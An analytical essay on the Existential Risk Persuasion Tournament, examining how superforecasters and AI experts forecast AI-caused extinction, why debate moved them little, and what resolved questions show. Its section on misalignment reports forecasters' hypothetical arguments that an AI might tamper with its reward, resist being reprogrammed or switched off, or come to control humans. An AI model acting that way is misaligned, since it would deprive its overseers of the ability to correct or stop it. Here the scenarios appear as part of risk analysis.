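The 0.24% for top-scoring AI experts is the most striking figure in the table and the least reliable. It is the median of five forecasts, so it depends on the answer of the one person in the middle. If that person had said 1% and the two above had said more, the median would have been 1%.

Five people are also too few to give a conventional 95% confidence interval for the median. When five people are drawn at random from a larger group, there is a 6.25% chance (2 × 0.5⁵) that all of them fall on the same side of that group's true median, so even an interval from the lowest forecast to the highest would reach only 93.75%. The 16 superforecasters give a firmer result, but a 95% interval for their median would still run from about the fourth-lowest forecast to the fourth-highest.

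The five experts' low median probably reflects a real difference from AI experts as a whole, and it fits the pattern that Hadshar reports across both groups. Given how the AI experts' forecasts were spread, probably between one in eight and one in five of them put extinction by 2100 at 0.24% or less. If so, five AI experts chosen at random would have a median that low only about 2% to 6% of the time. But the true difference could easily be several times larger or smaller, and any weighting scheme that used 0.24% as a measure of what the best-informed experts thought would rely mostly on one person's forecast.

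### How the most worried forecasters misjudged the others

The 2025 journal article by Karger and colleagues reports that the participants most convinced of the danger from AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

This would have lowered their reciprocal scores, so it helps explain why high scorers were less worried. How much the mistake should count against their forecasts depends partly on its size. Predicting 4% for a group whose median was 3% would be a trivial error, while predicting 20% would suggest that someone had little idea how unusual their own view was, and so had less reason to re-examine it.

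This mistake could also have been innocent. Worried experts with ties to effective altruism would have met many others who took AI extinction seriously, so their predictions may have fit the AI experts they knew but not the ones in the tournament. The 5% estimates in FRI's background material could have misled them further.

It would help to know whether sceptics made the opposite mistake. If people who gave AI extinction a one-in-a-million chance underestimated everyone else's forecasts by a similar factor, both sides were projecting their own views, and the error would be no reason to trust one side more. If the sceptics predicted other people's forecasts accurately, there would be more reason to trust them.

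Karger and colleagues also found that the most worried participants gave particularly extreme forecasts on long-range questions but not on short-range ones, such as those about 2024. They read this as a sign that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result, as with forecasts for 2100, which nobody can check soon.

But a careful forecaster who was worried about AI could have produced the same pattern. Most of the worried forecasters were concerned about systems far more capable than any that existed in 2022. Someone who expected such systems in the 2050s would have had good reason to give high risk estimates for 2100 without giving unusual forecasts for 2024. The working paper, as quoted by a reader of FRI's announcement, found "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between the most and least concerned forecasters on 45 shorter-run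 indicators. This agreement is equally consistent with two explanations. The two sides may have differed mainly over what advanced AI would eventually do, or each may have believed what it liked about the long run because those forecasts could not be checked soon.

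## How little the two groups moved

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that when everyone forecast alone in the first stage, the median estimate of AI extinction risk by 2100 was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. Over the four months to the end of October, the medians fell to 0.38% and 3%. The superforecasters therefore moved slightly further from the experts' original estimate.

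### The first and last forecasts

| AI extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in percentage points | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 0.5% | 6% | 5.5 | 12 |
| Final forecast | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 7.9 |
| Change | −24% | −50% | −52% | −34% |

The gap halved in percentage points, but the ratio between the two groups' medians fell by only a third. Karger said the ratio went from "maybe a 10x difference to a 10x difference", and that anyone who cares only about ratios would see little convergence. This slightly understates the change, but he gave the starting medians as round numbers and elsewhere in the interview confused the AI figures with those for total extinction risk, so the first row of the table is less reliable than the second.

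All the narrowing came from the experts. If the superforecasters had stayed at 0.5%, the final ratio would have been 6.

The gap in percentage points can also halve without anyone persuading anyone else. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies a person's odds, p ÷ (1 − p), by the evidence's likelihood ratio. Suppose both groups read the same reassuring news about AI and gave it a likelihood ratio of one half. The experts would fall from 6% to 3.1% and the superforecasters from 0.5% to 0.25%. The gap would shrink from 5.5 points to 2.8, but the ratio between their estimates would stay at about 12.

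Karger said the fall in the experts' odds could reflect either persuasion or news that people were paying more attention to AI safety. News that both groups saw would not explain everything, because the experts' odds fell by a factor of 2.1 and the superforecasters' by only 1.3. The superforecasters may have persuaded the experts, or the experts may have followed the news more closely than the superforecasters did.

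The convergence could also be due to chance. Karger said it was statistically significant (p below 0.05) if one treats the forecasts as independent, but he did not want to put much weight on that. Teammates read each other's reasoning, so their forecasts tend to move together. If 88 superforecasters worked in teams of a dozen, and any two teammates' changes had a correlation of 0.2, the usual correction would divide the sample size by 1 + 11 × 0.2, or 3.2. The 88 forecasts would then provide about as much information as 28 independent ones.

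Reviewers seem to have had a similar worry. The Unjournal (2024), which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the working paper. According to *Deep Analysis*, a summary that the AI model Claude wrote for the Unjournal, the evaluators complained that FRI had not estimated the dependence between forecasts and asked whether it had dealt adequately with dropout. The summary is labeled as unverified, so it is a weak source for what the evaluators wrote.

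Karger also said the groups converged on AI extinction by 2050 and on total extinction risk. These results are not independent evidence, because the same people answered all three questions and their answers were correlated. He gave no starting medians for AI catastrophe. The groups ended 9.87 percentage points apart on that question, a wider gap than they started with on extinction.

Surveys taken before and after the tournament also suggest that the superforecasters drifted away from the experts. In both, FRI asked participants how they would divide $50 billion among different risks if nobody were yet spending anything on them. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters gave AI the largest share in the first survey but gave nuclear risk more than AI in the second. Fewer people may have answered the second survey, which could account for some of the change.

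### What the medians can hide

People can change their minds without bringing the groups closer. Suppose three superforecasters start at 0.1%, 0.4% and 2%. If the lowest and highest swap forecasts, each changes by a factor of 20, but the group's median and spread stay the same. If those two instead move to 0.3% and 0.5%, the group's members agree much more, but their median is no closer to the experts'. If all three double their forecasts, the median moves closer to the experts', but the ratios between the three forecasts stay the same.

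The group medians show only how far apart the two groups were. A full account of the tournament would therefore also need to measure how much a typical person's forecast changed and how widely forecasts varied within each group, for example by the ratio of the 75th percentile to the 25th.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few minds changed during the tournament, "even among the most active participants". The final forecasts still ranged from about 0.1% to near certainty among the AI experts, and over many more orders of magnitude among the superforecasters, so neither group reached a consensus, however much its forecasts had narrowed. This counts against the idea that each group united against the other, which should have produced two tight clusters of forecasts.

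FRI seems to have kept the last forecast of everyone who left, which would prevent dropout alone from shifting the medians. But an expert who quit after the first stage is then counted as unmoved by the debate, despite never having debated a superforecaster. About half of the experts left, so the medians may understate how much the debate influenced those who stayed. Comparing the first and last forecasts of only the people who finished would avoid both problems.

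FRI's finding about the most active participants is useful because those people certainly heard the arguments. But participants chose how active to be, and those who wrote the most comments may have had the firmest opinions.

In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, FRI asked a few of the forecasters whether they wanted to revise their answers, and Astral Codex Ten reports that they mostly did not. The sample is small, but if GPT-4 didn't change their minds, it is less likely that the quieter news of summer 2022 moved the superforecasters much, though the experts may have reacted differently.

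### Nuclear and biological risk

FRI said that few minds changed across the whole tournament, not just on AI. Karger named AI extinction as one of the few long-run questions on which he did see convergence.

Part of the reason may be that the AI gap had more room to narrow. The nuclear experts finished at 0.55% for extinction by 2100 and the superforecasters at 0.074%. If that gap had halved during the tournament, as the AI gap did, it would have narrowed by less than half a percentage point, compared with almost three points for AI, and few readers would have noticed. As ratios, the final gaps were nearly the same, with the experts' estimate 7.4 times the superforecasters' for nuclear risk and 7.9 times for AI.

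Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and forecasters can study the arsenals, the war plans and the near misses. Specialists' and superforecasters' final estimates of nuclear risk still differed by a factor of seven, so the novelty of AI cannot be the only reason that debate moved the two groups so little.

FRI asked about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens only once, after the debates, so there are no earlier answers to compare. On a milder question about natural plagues, Alexander reports final answers of 8% from the experts and 4% from the superforecasters, only a factor of two apart. Both groups could start from the same centuries of data, and he thought both answers were reasonable readings of the historical record.

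### Why debate should have brought them closer

Karger and colleagues write in their 2025 article that the result would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents, who revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule as they gather evidence. Such agents would have two reasons to move towards each other. Each would learn the other's evidence, and each could also treat the other's opinion as evidence, because a well-informed person who says 6% presumably has some reason for it.

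The economist Robert Aumann proved a strict version of this in 1976. If two people start with the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities are common knowledge (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on), then those current probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have different evidence.

If the two XPT groups had given each other's first forecasts equal weight, by averaging the logarithms of their odds, both would have ended up at about 1.8%. Instead, on the same scale, the experts' median moved only about 29% of the way towards the superforecasters' starting point. The superforecasters' median fell, moving away from the experts' starting point by 11% of the initial gap. Giving the experts' opinions any positive weight would have raised it. So either the superforecasters gave those opinions almost no weight, or something else that lowered their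 estimates of the risk outweighed them.

The superforecasters were not necessarily unreasonable to move so little, since they may have expected the experts' answers. Before making their first forecasts, participants had seen a list of earlier estimates of AI risk, and they had also predicted what both groups would say. A superforecaster who answered 0.5% and correctly predicted that AI experts would answer about 6% had already taken the experts' view into account, so having that prediction confirmed in the third stage should not have changed the forecast.

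By the same reasoning, a Bayesian among the worried participants should have lowered their estimate somewhat. Karger and colleagues found that these participants had overestimated how worried the others were, so meeting the others gave them new and reassuring information. The experts' median did fall, so this part of the pattern fits the theory fairly well.

Opinions also lose value when they share a source. Karger recalls exchanges in which an expert based a forecast on Toby Ord's book and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's belief and not evidence. These discussions made no progress. Ten experts who all rely on Ord add little to what he had already published, so the superforecaster had a point. But the reply would have been unfair to an expert who had checked Ord's reasoning and found it sound. Karger saw forecasts change more when someone pointed out a specific fact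 that a teammate had missed.

Some evidence is hard to convey. Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster whose account Alexander quotes, had an impression that the most general AI systems had gone from matching under 1% of human cognition a decade earlier to about 10% in 2022, but he could not turn this into anything solid enough to show a sceptic. He writes that he had forgotten that some smart people thought recent progress was mostly hype, and that he was not prepared to argue with them.

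McCluskey's main success was with a teammate who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical work on cause and effect, and the teammate came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the teammate had other, similar doubts that never came up. If a forecast of 0.5% rests on half a dozen doubts, removing one may barely change it, so months of good discussion could change the forecasts very little.

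Hearing the other side's reasons can even make its opinion less persuasive. Alexander, who did not take part in the tournament and was far more worried than either group, says he is tempted to update when he thinks of unspecified experts applying their expertise, but less so when he hears the actual arguments and finds them bad. Something similar may have happened in the merged teams, where each group could see how weak some of the other's reasoning was.

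### Confirming evidence or different starting points

Karger and colleagues prefer a psychological explanation. They suggest that participants were "boundedly rational", meaning that they had limited time and attention, and that they looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed as the risk of embarrassing feedback receded. Someone forecasting an event in 2024 has reason to look for mistakes, because the answer will soon be public. A forecaster who won't be embarrassed by a wrong answer about 2100 can instead collect reasons for the view they came with. After four months, both sides may have better arguments for the positions they held at the start.

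Their two supporting findings are that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and that they overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. As the previous section argued, careful people who expected dangerous AI to arrive late could have shown both patterns. Aumann's result applies only to people who start with the same priors, and the superforecasters and experts did not. Someone who starts out believing that dramatic predictions about technology usually fail can hear every argument, follow Bayes' rule perfectly, and still end up with a much lower estimate of the risk than someone with a different prior.

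The two explanations predict different responses to mixed evidence. People with different priors who agree on what a piece of evidence means will move in the same direction, as in the example of the reassuring news, while people who accept only what suits them will move apart. In the XPT both medians fell, which looks more like a common response than polarisation. However, medians can conceal individuals moving in opposite directions, so this does not rule out the psychological explanation.

 

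Moving apart does not prove bias either. Suppose an AI company announces that it has tripled its safety staff. One person may conclude that the problem is under control, and another that the company has found something alarming. Both could be reasoning well from different background beliefs. To distinguish such reasoning from bias, researchers would have to ask people beforehand how they would interpret the announcement, then check whether they interpreted it that way. The tournament asked no conditional questions about AI extinction, as Hadshar notes, so participants had not said in advance how they would interpret new evidence.

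An experiment could test more directly whether embarrassment matters. Organisers could tell a random half of participants that, the following month, a panel would publish an assessment of their reasoning about 2100. If people resist good arguments because nobody will expose their mistakes, this group should change its forecasts more than the other half. If the disagreement comes from honest differences in priors, the announcement should make little difference. Researchers could also offer everyone a choice of articles, labelled by conclusion, and record which ones they opened, although a sceptic who skips an alarming article may distrust its author.

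The short-range questions have not settled the disagreement, and neither group has yet had the embarrassing feedback that might have changed its forecasting habits. The most and least worried participants largely agreed on these questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute later found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

### Whether the format was to blame

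A simpler possibility, which Karger concedes, is that the tournament's structure was poorly suited to changing minds. FRI did not put people in a room, require them to spend two hours on a video call, or have anyone step in to find out why two participants were not converging.

One participant commented under FRI's announcement that they had often been in conversations where both people learned something and updated their beliefs, but could not recall this happening in an asynchronous comment thread. Someone in a conversation can ask "why do you think that?" five times in ten minutes, but the same exchange could have taken more than a month in the tournament, where other participants reported waiting a week for feedback. Another participant thought that teams of three to five would have been more engaging than a dozen usernames, and that experts should have answered only the questions in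 their own field.

The number of questions also limited the time participants could spend on each one. Clancy reports that they spent "dozens" of hours in total. Someone who spent 40 hours on 15 questions would have had only two hours and 40 minutes for each, including research, writing, reading other people's notes and up to four rounds of forecasting.

Another explanation is fatigue. One participant pointed out that by the time the superforecasters and experts met, people had been taking part for months, and FRI no longer required them to post in the forum, as it had in the first team stage. People therefore had the least energy for the exchange that mattered most for persuasion. The same participant thought other causes were stronger, including a tendency for experts to overrate the risks and for superforecasters to underrate them, and wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged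 "tribal stubbornness".

FRI could check its own data for effects of team loyalty. If loyalty mattered, forecasts within each original team should have converged in the second stage and stayed close after the merger. The wide spread in the final forecasts suggests that loyalty did not produce much agreement, but loyalty can make people defend a side without agreeing on a number.

The prizes may not have helped as much as FRI hoped. Karger says teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and FRI paid the winners cash. People can find a comment useful without changing their forecast, and they may tend to vote for comments that support what they already think. More experts than superforecasters dropped out, so when an expert argued for a high risk, most of the teammates voting would usually have been sceptics.

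Older research shows that repeated forecasting can produce much more agreement than the tournament did. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) describes the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation tested in a series of experiments. Participants answer a questionnaire, receive an anonymous statistical summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. In most cases opinions converged strongly, with the spread shrinking each round.

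Agreement of that kind is not necessarily a sign of learning, because people who see the group's average may drift towards it just to avoid standing out. But other RAND experiments found that the anonymous procedure made group estimates more accurate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion made them less accurate more often than not. The video calls that some participants wanted might therefore have brought the two groups' estimates closer together without making them more accurate.

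The researchers may now regret giving up anonymity. *Deep Analysis* quotes the 2025 article as saying that the XPT drew on Delphi, but that forecasters were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage, and that this choice "may have been a mistake". The argument is that people find it easier to change their minds in private, when they have not committed themselves in public. Because the quotation comes from *Deep Analysis*, it needs checking against the article. The argument can hold even if, as one participant remembered, the usernames were mostly anonymous. A person who has defended 0.1% for weeks under one username has a position to protect in front of teammates, whether or not they know the person's real name.

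The best evidence that the XPT's format was not to blame for the lack of movement comes from a later FRI project on AI risk. It brought together 22 people, some very worried and some very sceptical, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on this one subject. Karger believes they largely understood each other's arguments by the end, but they converged very little despite the better format and extra time. They may have been harder to move than an ordinary superforecaster or AI expert, because FRI had picked people who disagreed much more than the XPT's two groups did, with medians of 25% and 0.1%. Even so, Karger says he has seen no evidence that 1,000 hours would produce agreement.

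## The arguments the teams recorded and the follow-up survey

The two groups barely persuaded each other. FRI kept a record of their arguments in the form of rationales, in which each team summarised its members' reasons for high and low forecasts. Hadshar sorted the points from nine teams by subject. After the tournament, most participants also answered a postmortem survey, in which FRI asked how likely extinction would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. The answers show how much of the disagreement remains when everyone assumes that AGI arrives by then.

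Most of the arguments concern one of four steps. Someone has to build sufficiently advanced AI before 2100, its goals have to conflict with human survival, people have to give it power or fail to stop it taking power, and it has to be able to kill nearly everyone. Suppose one person gives these steps probabilities of 80%, 50%, 50% and 15%, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying them gives 3%, the AI experts' median. A second person who gives 48%, 30%, 30% and 9% gets 0.39%, almost exactly the superforecasters' median. This invented example shows that moderate differences at every step can produce an eightfold gap. Even if the second person adopted the first person's 80% for the first step, their forecast would rise only to 0.65%.

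The steps overlap in practice. Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that an early AI could have dangerous goals but be too weak to hurt anyone. Some teams also worried about ordinary military AI starting a nuclear war, which would not require AGI.

Hadshar's summary does not record how many people held each view or how much weight they gave it. FRI also found that teams had listed a few arguments for high forecasts as arguments for low ones. The rationales are therefore a better guide to what people argued than to why the medians came out as they did.

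### Whether advanced AI arrives in time

Forecasters who expected advanced AI fairly soon cited systems that Google and its sister company DeepMind had presented in the first half of 2022, which wrote computer programs, solved mathematical problems and turned descriptions into images. One forecaster thought that most machine-learning researchers ten years earlier would have considered any of these very unlikely by 2022. Another team noted that GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic although nobody had programmed it to, and expected more such abilities to appear as models grew. Several people relied on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that bigger models and more computing power will produce AGI without a new theoretical breakthrough. One team added that AI might eventually contribute enough to AI research to speed up its own development.

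Sceptics replied that deep learning, the method behind all these systems, might have limits that no amount of computing power would remove. AGI would then need at least one scientific breakthrough, whose timing nobody can predict. They could also cite about 75 years of premature predictions. McCluskey recalls them comparing AI with the internet, which had done less for economic growth than its enthusiasts expected. A more unusual argument was that hostile states, criminals and protesters would delay any emerging AGI by attacking it, for example by corrupting its training data.

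Past predictions have been poor enough to justify distrusting anyone's date for AGI, but that record is a weaker reason to doubt AGI by 2100 than AGI by 2030. Most superforecasters seem to have accepted this. Their median forecast was a 74.8% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, compared with 87% among the five AI experts who answered. If those figures are roughly right, disagreement about whether AGI will arrive by 2100 explains very little of the gap between the two groups' extinction forecasts for that year.

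### Whether it would be misaligned

One team's AI expert gave the most developed argument for expecting misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. Developers often train a system by giving it a numerical reward for good behaviour. A capable enough system might find it easier to tamper with the source of the reward than to earn it. People who noticed would want to reprogram the system or switch it off, and a system that could foresee this would have a reason to stop them. In other scenarios, which involved no conflict, an AI told to prevent metal from corroding might remove oxygen from the atmosphere, or one that ran better in the cold might cool the planet.

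On the other side, forecasters asked what an AI would gain by harming people. One thought it would be more likely to control humans than to destroy them, since they could be useful. Another noted that space has far more resources than Earth. Several expected safety research to keep growing, perhaps with some AI systems checking others. One team thought forecasters tend to underestimate defences when they imagine new threats.

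The argument about rewards does not depend on AI having ill intent, so denying ill intent does not rebut it. The prediction that AI would control people rather than kill them is a better objection to a high forecast, but only because the tournament counted deaths.

The more worried forecasters also argued that safety research was falling behind. One cited a separate forecasting tournament in which participants had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. The forecaster acknowledged that a single benchmark is weak evidence.

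### Whether people would hand it control

The two sides disagreed about whether anyone would let AI control nuclear weapons. One sceptic argued that nobody had a reason to, since the delays built into nuclear warfare meant that faster decisions would bring little benefit, while a misread sensor could start a war. A member of another team argued that militaries were already looking for ways to respond faster to a suspected attack, and might wrongly conclude that AI was less likely than a person to launch by mistake.

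Sceptics also expected regulation once the danger became clear. One suggested that the countries where most AGI researchers want to live could pass laws steering them towards safer work. Their opponents thought governments and companies would give AI more and more responsibility because it was efficient and convenient, and that profit would outweigh caution. They also argued that there might be no time to write laws if quadrupling the size of a model unexpectedly produced AGI.

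The sceptics made a convincing case that handing over control to AI would be foolish, but their forecasts hold only if almost everybody avoids this mistake for decades. One team worried that "all it takes is one careless actor". This overstates the risk, because it assumes that the rest of the world, including its other AI systems, could not contain the damage.

### Whether it could kill nearly everyone

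Sceptics' most concrete evidence concerned the difficulty of killing nearly everyone. The tournament counted extinction as a population below 5,000. One forecaster noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps 10,000 belong to uncontacted tribes, and argued that killing them would take a lot of resources and be pointless. Another team reasoned that an AGI at war with humanity would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate raccoons. A third expected the major military powers to attack while a hostile AI was still trying to secure the mines, factories and robots it would need.

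The more worried forecasters suggested engineered pathogens, self-replicating microscopic machines, nuclear war and technologies nobody has thought of yet. One team doubted the pathogens and the microscopic machines. It argued that designing a deadly pathogen takes laboratory experiments as well as intelligence, and that somebody then has to manufacture and spread it, possibly with help from the intended victims.

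The argument about remote populations works well against weapons that have to reach people, but it fails against a change to the atmosphere or climate, which would kill remote populations too, without anyone having to find them. A sceptic has to show separately that AI could not bring about such a change.

The groups seem to have differed mainly over whether AI would cause a catastrophe, rather than whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The AI experts' median was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for AI catastrophe by 2100 and 7.9 times for AI extinction, so going from the death of a tenth of humanity to the death of almost everyone widened the gap by a factor of only about 1.4. The groups also largely agreed that AGI would exist by 2100, so most of their disagreement was probably about whether advanced AI would turn against people and whether people could stop it before it did enormous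 harm. This is a rough inference from medians, but the postmortem survey supports it.

### How forecasts changed if AGI arrived

FRI ran the survey between November 2022 and February 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT during that time. Unlike the tournament, the survey offered no rewards for accuracy and no discussion. FRI defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. It defined transformative AI (TAI) by its economic effect, as a year in which world GDP exceeds 115% of its previous peak.

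The table gives medians for the 78 superforecasters and up to 23 AI experts who responded. The first row comes from the same people's tournament forecasts.

| Extinction forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
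| By 2100, if TAI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, if TAI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

Respondents were less worried than the full groups, whose medians were 0.38% and 3%. Among superforecasters who answered both questions, assuming AGI raised the forecast by a factor of 4.4. The factor appears to be 2.6 in a working paper passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, because the passage compares the superforecasters' 1% with the full group's 0.38%.

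Assuming AGI by 2070 removed any disagreement about whether it would arrive by then, but the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters'. Timing therefore explains only a limited part of the gap. The law of total probability shows this more clearly. If A is the arrival of AGI by 2070 and E is extinction caused by AI by 2100, then

P(E) = P(A) × P(E given A) + P(not-A) × P(E given not-A)

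Superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance. With a 1% risk if AGI arrives by then, those futures contribute 0.13 × 1%, or 0.13%, to the superforecasters' total risk of 0.225%. That leaves about 0.1 percentage points for all other paths, such as AGI that arrives in the 2080s or a war started by less capable AI. Dividing this remainder by the 87% chance that AGI does not arrive by 2070 gives a risk of about 0.11% in those futures.

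AI experts gave AGI by 2070 a 20% chance. By the same calculation, futures with AGI by 2070 account for 1.2 points of the experts' 2% total risk. The risk in futures without AGI by then is 1%, about nine times the superforecasters' figure. If the superforecasters had adopted the experts' 20% and changed nothing else, their total would have risen only from 0.225% to about 0.29%.

The formula holds for each consistent forecaster, but not necessarily for a group's medians, which may come from different people. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI at 2%, 10% and 50%, and the chance of extinction if it arrives at 10%, 0.1% and 1%, in the same order. The medians are 10% and 1%, which multiply to 0.1%. But multiplying each person's own two estimates gives 0.2%, 0.01% and 0.5%, with a median of 0.2%.

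The survey's wording is a more serious problem. As Hadshar quotes it, the conditional question was about the probability of "human extinction", with no requirement that AI be the cause. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was already 1%. Many respondents probably assumed the question was about AI, but anyone who took it literally would have included extinction from nuclear war or pandemics. The effect of assuming AGI could therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

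The forecasts for 2200 show that the groups also disagreed about when the risk would come. Assuming AGI by 2070, superforecasters placed about two-thirds of the total risk through 2200 in the період after 2100, while AI experts placed only about a seventh there. Superforecasters seem to have expected any danger to develop slowly after AGI arrived. Some may have thought that an AI would need many decades to gain enough power to threaten everyone. FRI did not ask for forecasts to 2200 that didn't assume AGI, so there is no way to tell how much of the narrowing between the groups' forecasts comes from the longer period alone.

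### Why 13% and 50% can both be right

The superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, which looks odd because they also gave "advanced AI" a 50% chance of existing by 2060, as Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The tournament and the survey used four different milestones.

| Milestone | What has to happen | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
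| Advanced AI | One system passes four tests | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
| AGI as judged by Bostrom | Bostrom affirms that it exists | 20.5% by 2050 | 46% by 2050 |
| AGI in the survey | Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or a comparable transformation | 13% by 2070 | 20% by 2070 |
| TAI in the survey | World GDP exceeds 115% of its previous peak | 3.8% by 2070 | 15% by 2070 |

To count as advanced AI, a single system has to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it. It also has to answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. A system could do all of this even if it were very expensive to run and unable to do physical work. To fully substitute for human labour, it would also have to do the work of nurses and builders cheaply. It is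 therefore reasonable to expect advanced AI by 2060 and still doubt that AI will fully substitute for human labour by 2070.

Different definitions probably explain most of the gap between the two forecasts, but some respondents also gave inconsistent answers. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of 50% or more, while about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years (by the end of 2072). Among all experts, the figures were 36% and 61%.

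The answers about economic growth are harder to defend. The survey defined TAI as growth of more than 15%, and asked for the probability of TAI by 2070 and of growth above 15% by 2100. The probability for the later date should have been at least as high, but the superforecasters' median fell from 3.8% for 2070 to 3% for 2100, and the AI experts' fell from 15% to 5%. The use of medians can't explain this, because if everyone in a group gives the later date a probability at least as high as the earlier one, the group's median must do the same. The label "transformative AI" apparently influenced people more than its definition, which is a reason to treat the forecasts conditional on TAI with caution.

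Indirect estimates of the superforecasters' views can be misleading for similar reasons. FRI put some of their forecasts into a model by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, that estimates when developers will be able to obtain enough computing power to train transformative AI. Cotra defined this as AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The model gave about a 35% chance by 2070, roughly nine times what superforecasters said when FRI asked them directly. But this result also depends on Cotra's assumptions about how much computing power is needed, which the superforecasters did not necessarily share.

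### Agreement about the near future

FRI also compared the third of participants most worried about human extinction from AI with the least worried third. Their median estimates of that risk by 2100 were 7.5% and 0.01%, but according to the working paper, the two groups largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators. Superforecasters and experts also gave nearly the same forecasts for 2030 on three AI benchmarks, which test competition mathematics, exam-style questions across many subjects, and comprehension of long texts. The working paper concludes that expecting AI progress to stall was not the main reason superforecasters doubted the danger.

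Superforecasters and experts agreed less about AI's consequences than about its benchmark scores. Superforecasters gave a 2.75% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2100, while the median among all experts was 19%. Although the groups agreed more about benchmarks, the Forecasting Research Institute later found that AI had progressed faster on them than forecasters expected.

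In the account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, McCluskey suggests that much of the dispute was over what benchmark scores mean. One person may see a model that excels at mathematics as a narrow tool, and another as a step towards general intelligence. This may explain why people could agree on the scores and still differ about advanced AI. It cannot explain most of the disagreement about extinction, because the groups' medians still differed by a factor of six on the survey's conditional question, where everyone had to assume that general intelligence had arrived.

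If the dispute is mainly about how very advanced AI would behave, news over the next few years may not settle it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in a later project with 22 participants, some worried about AI and some sceptical. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, events whose outcomes will be known by 2030 accounted for little of their disagreement about 2100.

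### Where to put the next dollar

Despite these differences, the two groups had similar priorities. Before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks, and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time. FRI also asked them to divide $50 billion from scratch. AI's percentage shares were smallest on this question, but it still came first, except in the superforecasters' second survey, when it came second to nuclear risk.

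Hadshar suggests that forecasters thought AI risk was underfunded compared with other dangers. Extra money could then do more good against a smaller risk than a larger one. Suppose the benefit of extra money is proportional to the size of a risk divided by current spending on it. If nuclear catastrophe is twice as likely as AI catastrophe but already receives ten times as much money, another dollar does five times as much good when spent on reducing AI risk. Superforecasters had a second reason to favour AI, because they thought it about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100.

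This common ground could help a foundation that has already decided to spend money on existential risk, because the foundation could favour AI without deciding which group was right. It is much less helpful to a government deciding how much to spend on these risks in total. Someone who puts the chance of AI extinction at one in a million still has to divide the $10,000, and may give AI the largest share while believing that society should spend very little on any of them.

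## What later results and surveys add

Nobody can yet check the tournament's forecasts for 2100, but some of its short-term questions now have answers. Researchers have also asked other people and AI systems its question about AI catastrophe, or a similar one.

### The questions that have resolved

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could score 38 questions about AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. FRI counts 172 questions in all, presumably because many of the original 59 asked about several dates or quantities.

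Both groups underestimated AI progress. Three of the AI questions concerned the mathematics, exam and reading benchmarks, called MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. A fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

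| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts did better on all four. A general speeding-up of AI would produce all four results together, so they should not be counted as independent tests. If they amount to a single test, they favour the experts by only between two to one and four to one, for someone who began with no preference between the groups. Multiplying the four ratios would wrongly raise that to about 65 to one. The superforecasters had already appeared to guess too low in July 2023, when Astral Codex Ten pointed to a leaked figure of $63 million for training GPT-4. Their median for the most expensive training run by 2024 had been $35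 million.

On two climate questions, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters and were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Two questions are limited evidence, but they suggest that the experts' greater accuracy on AI may partly reflect a tendency to expect a lot from the technology in their own field.

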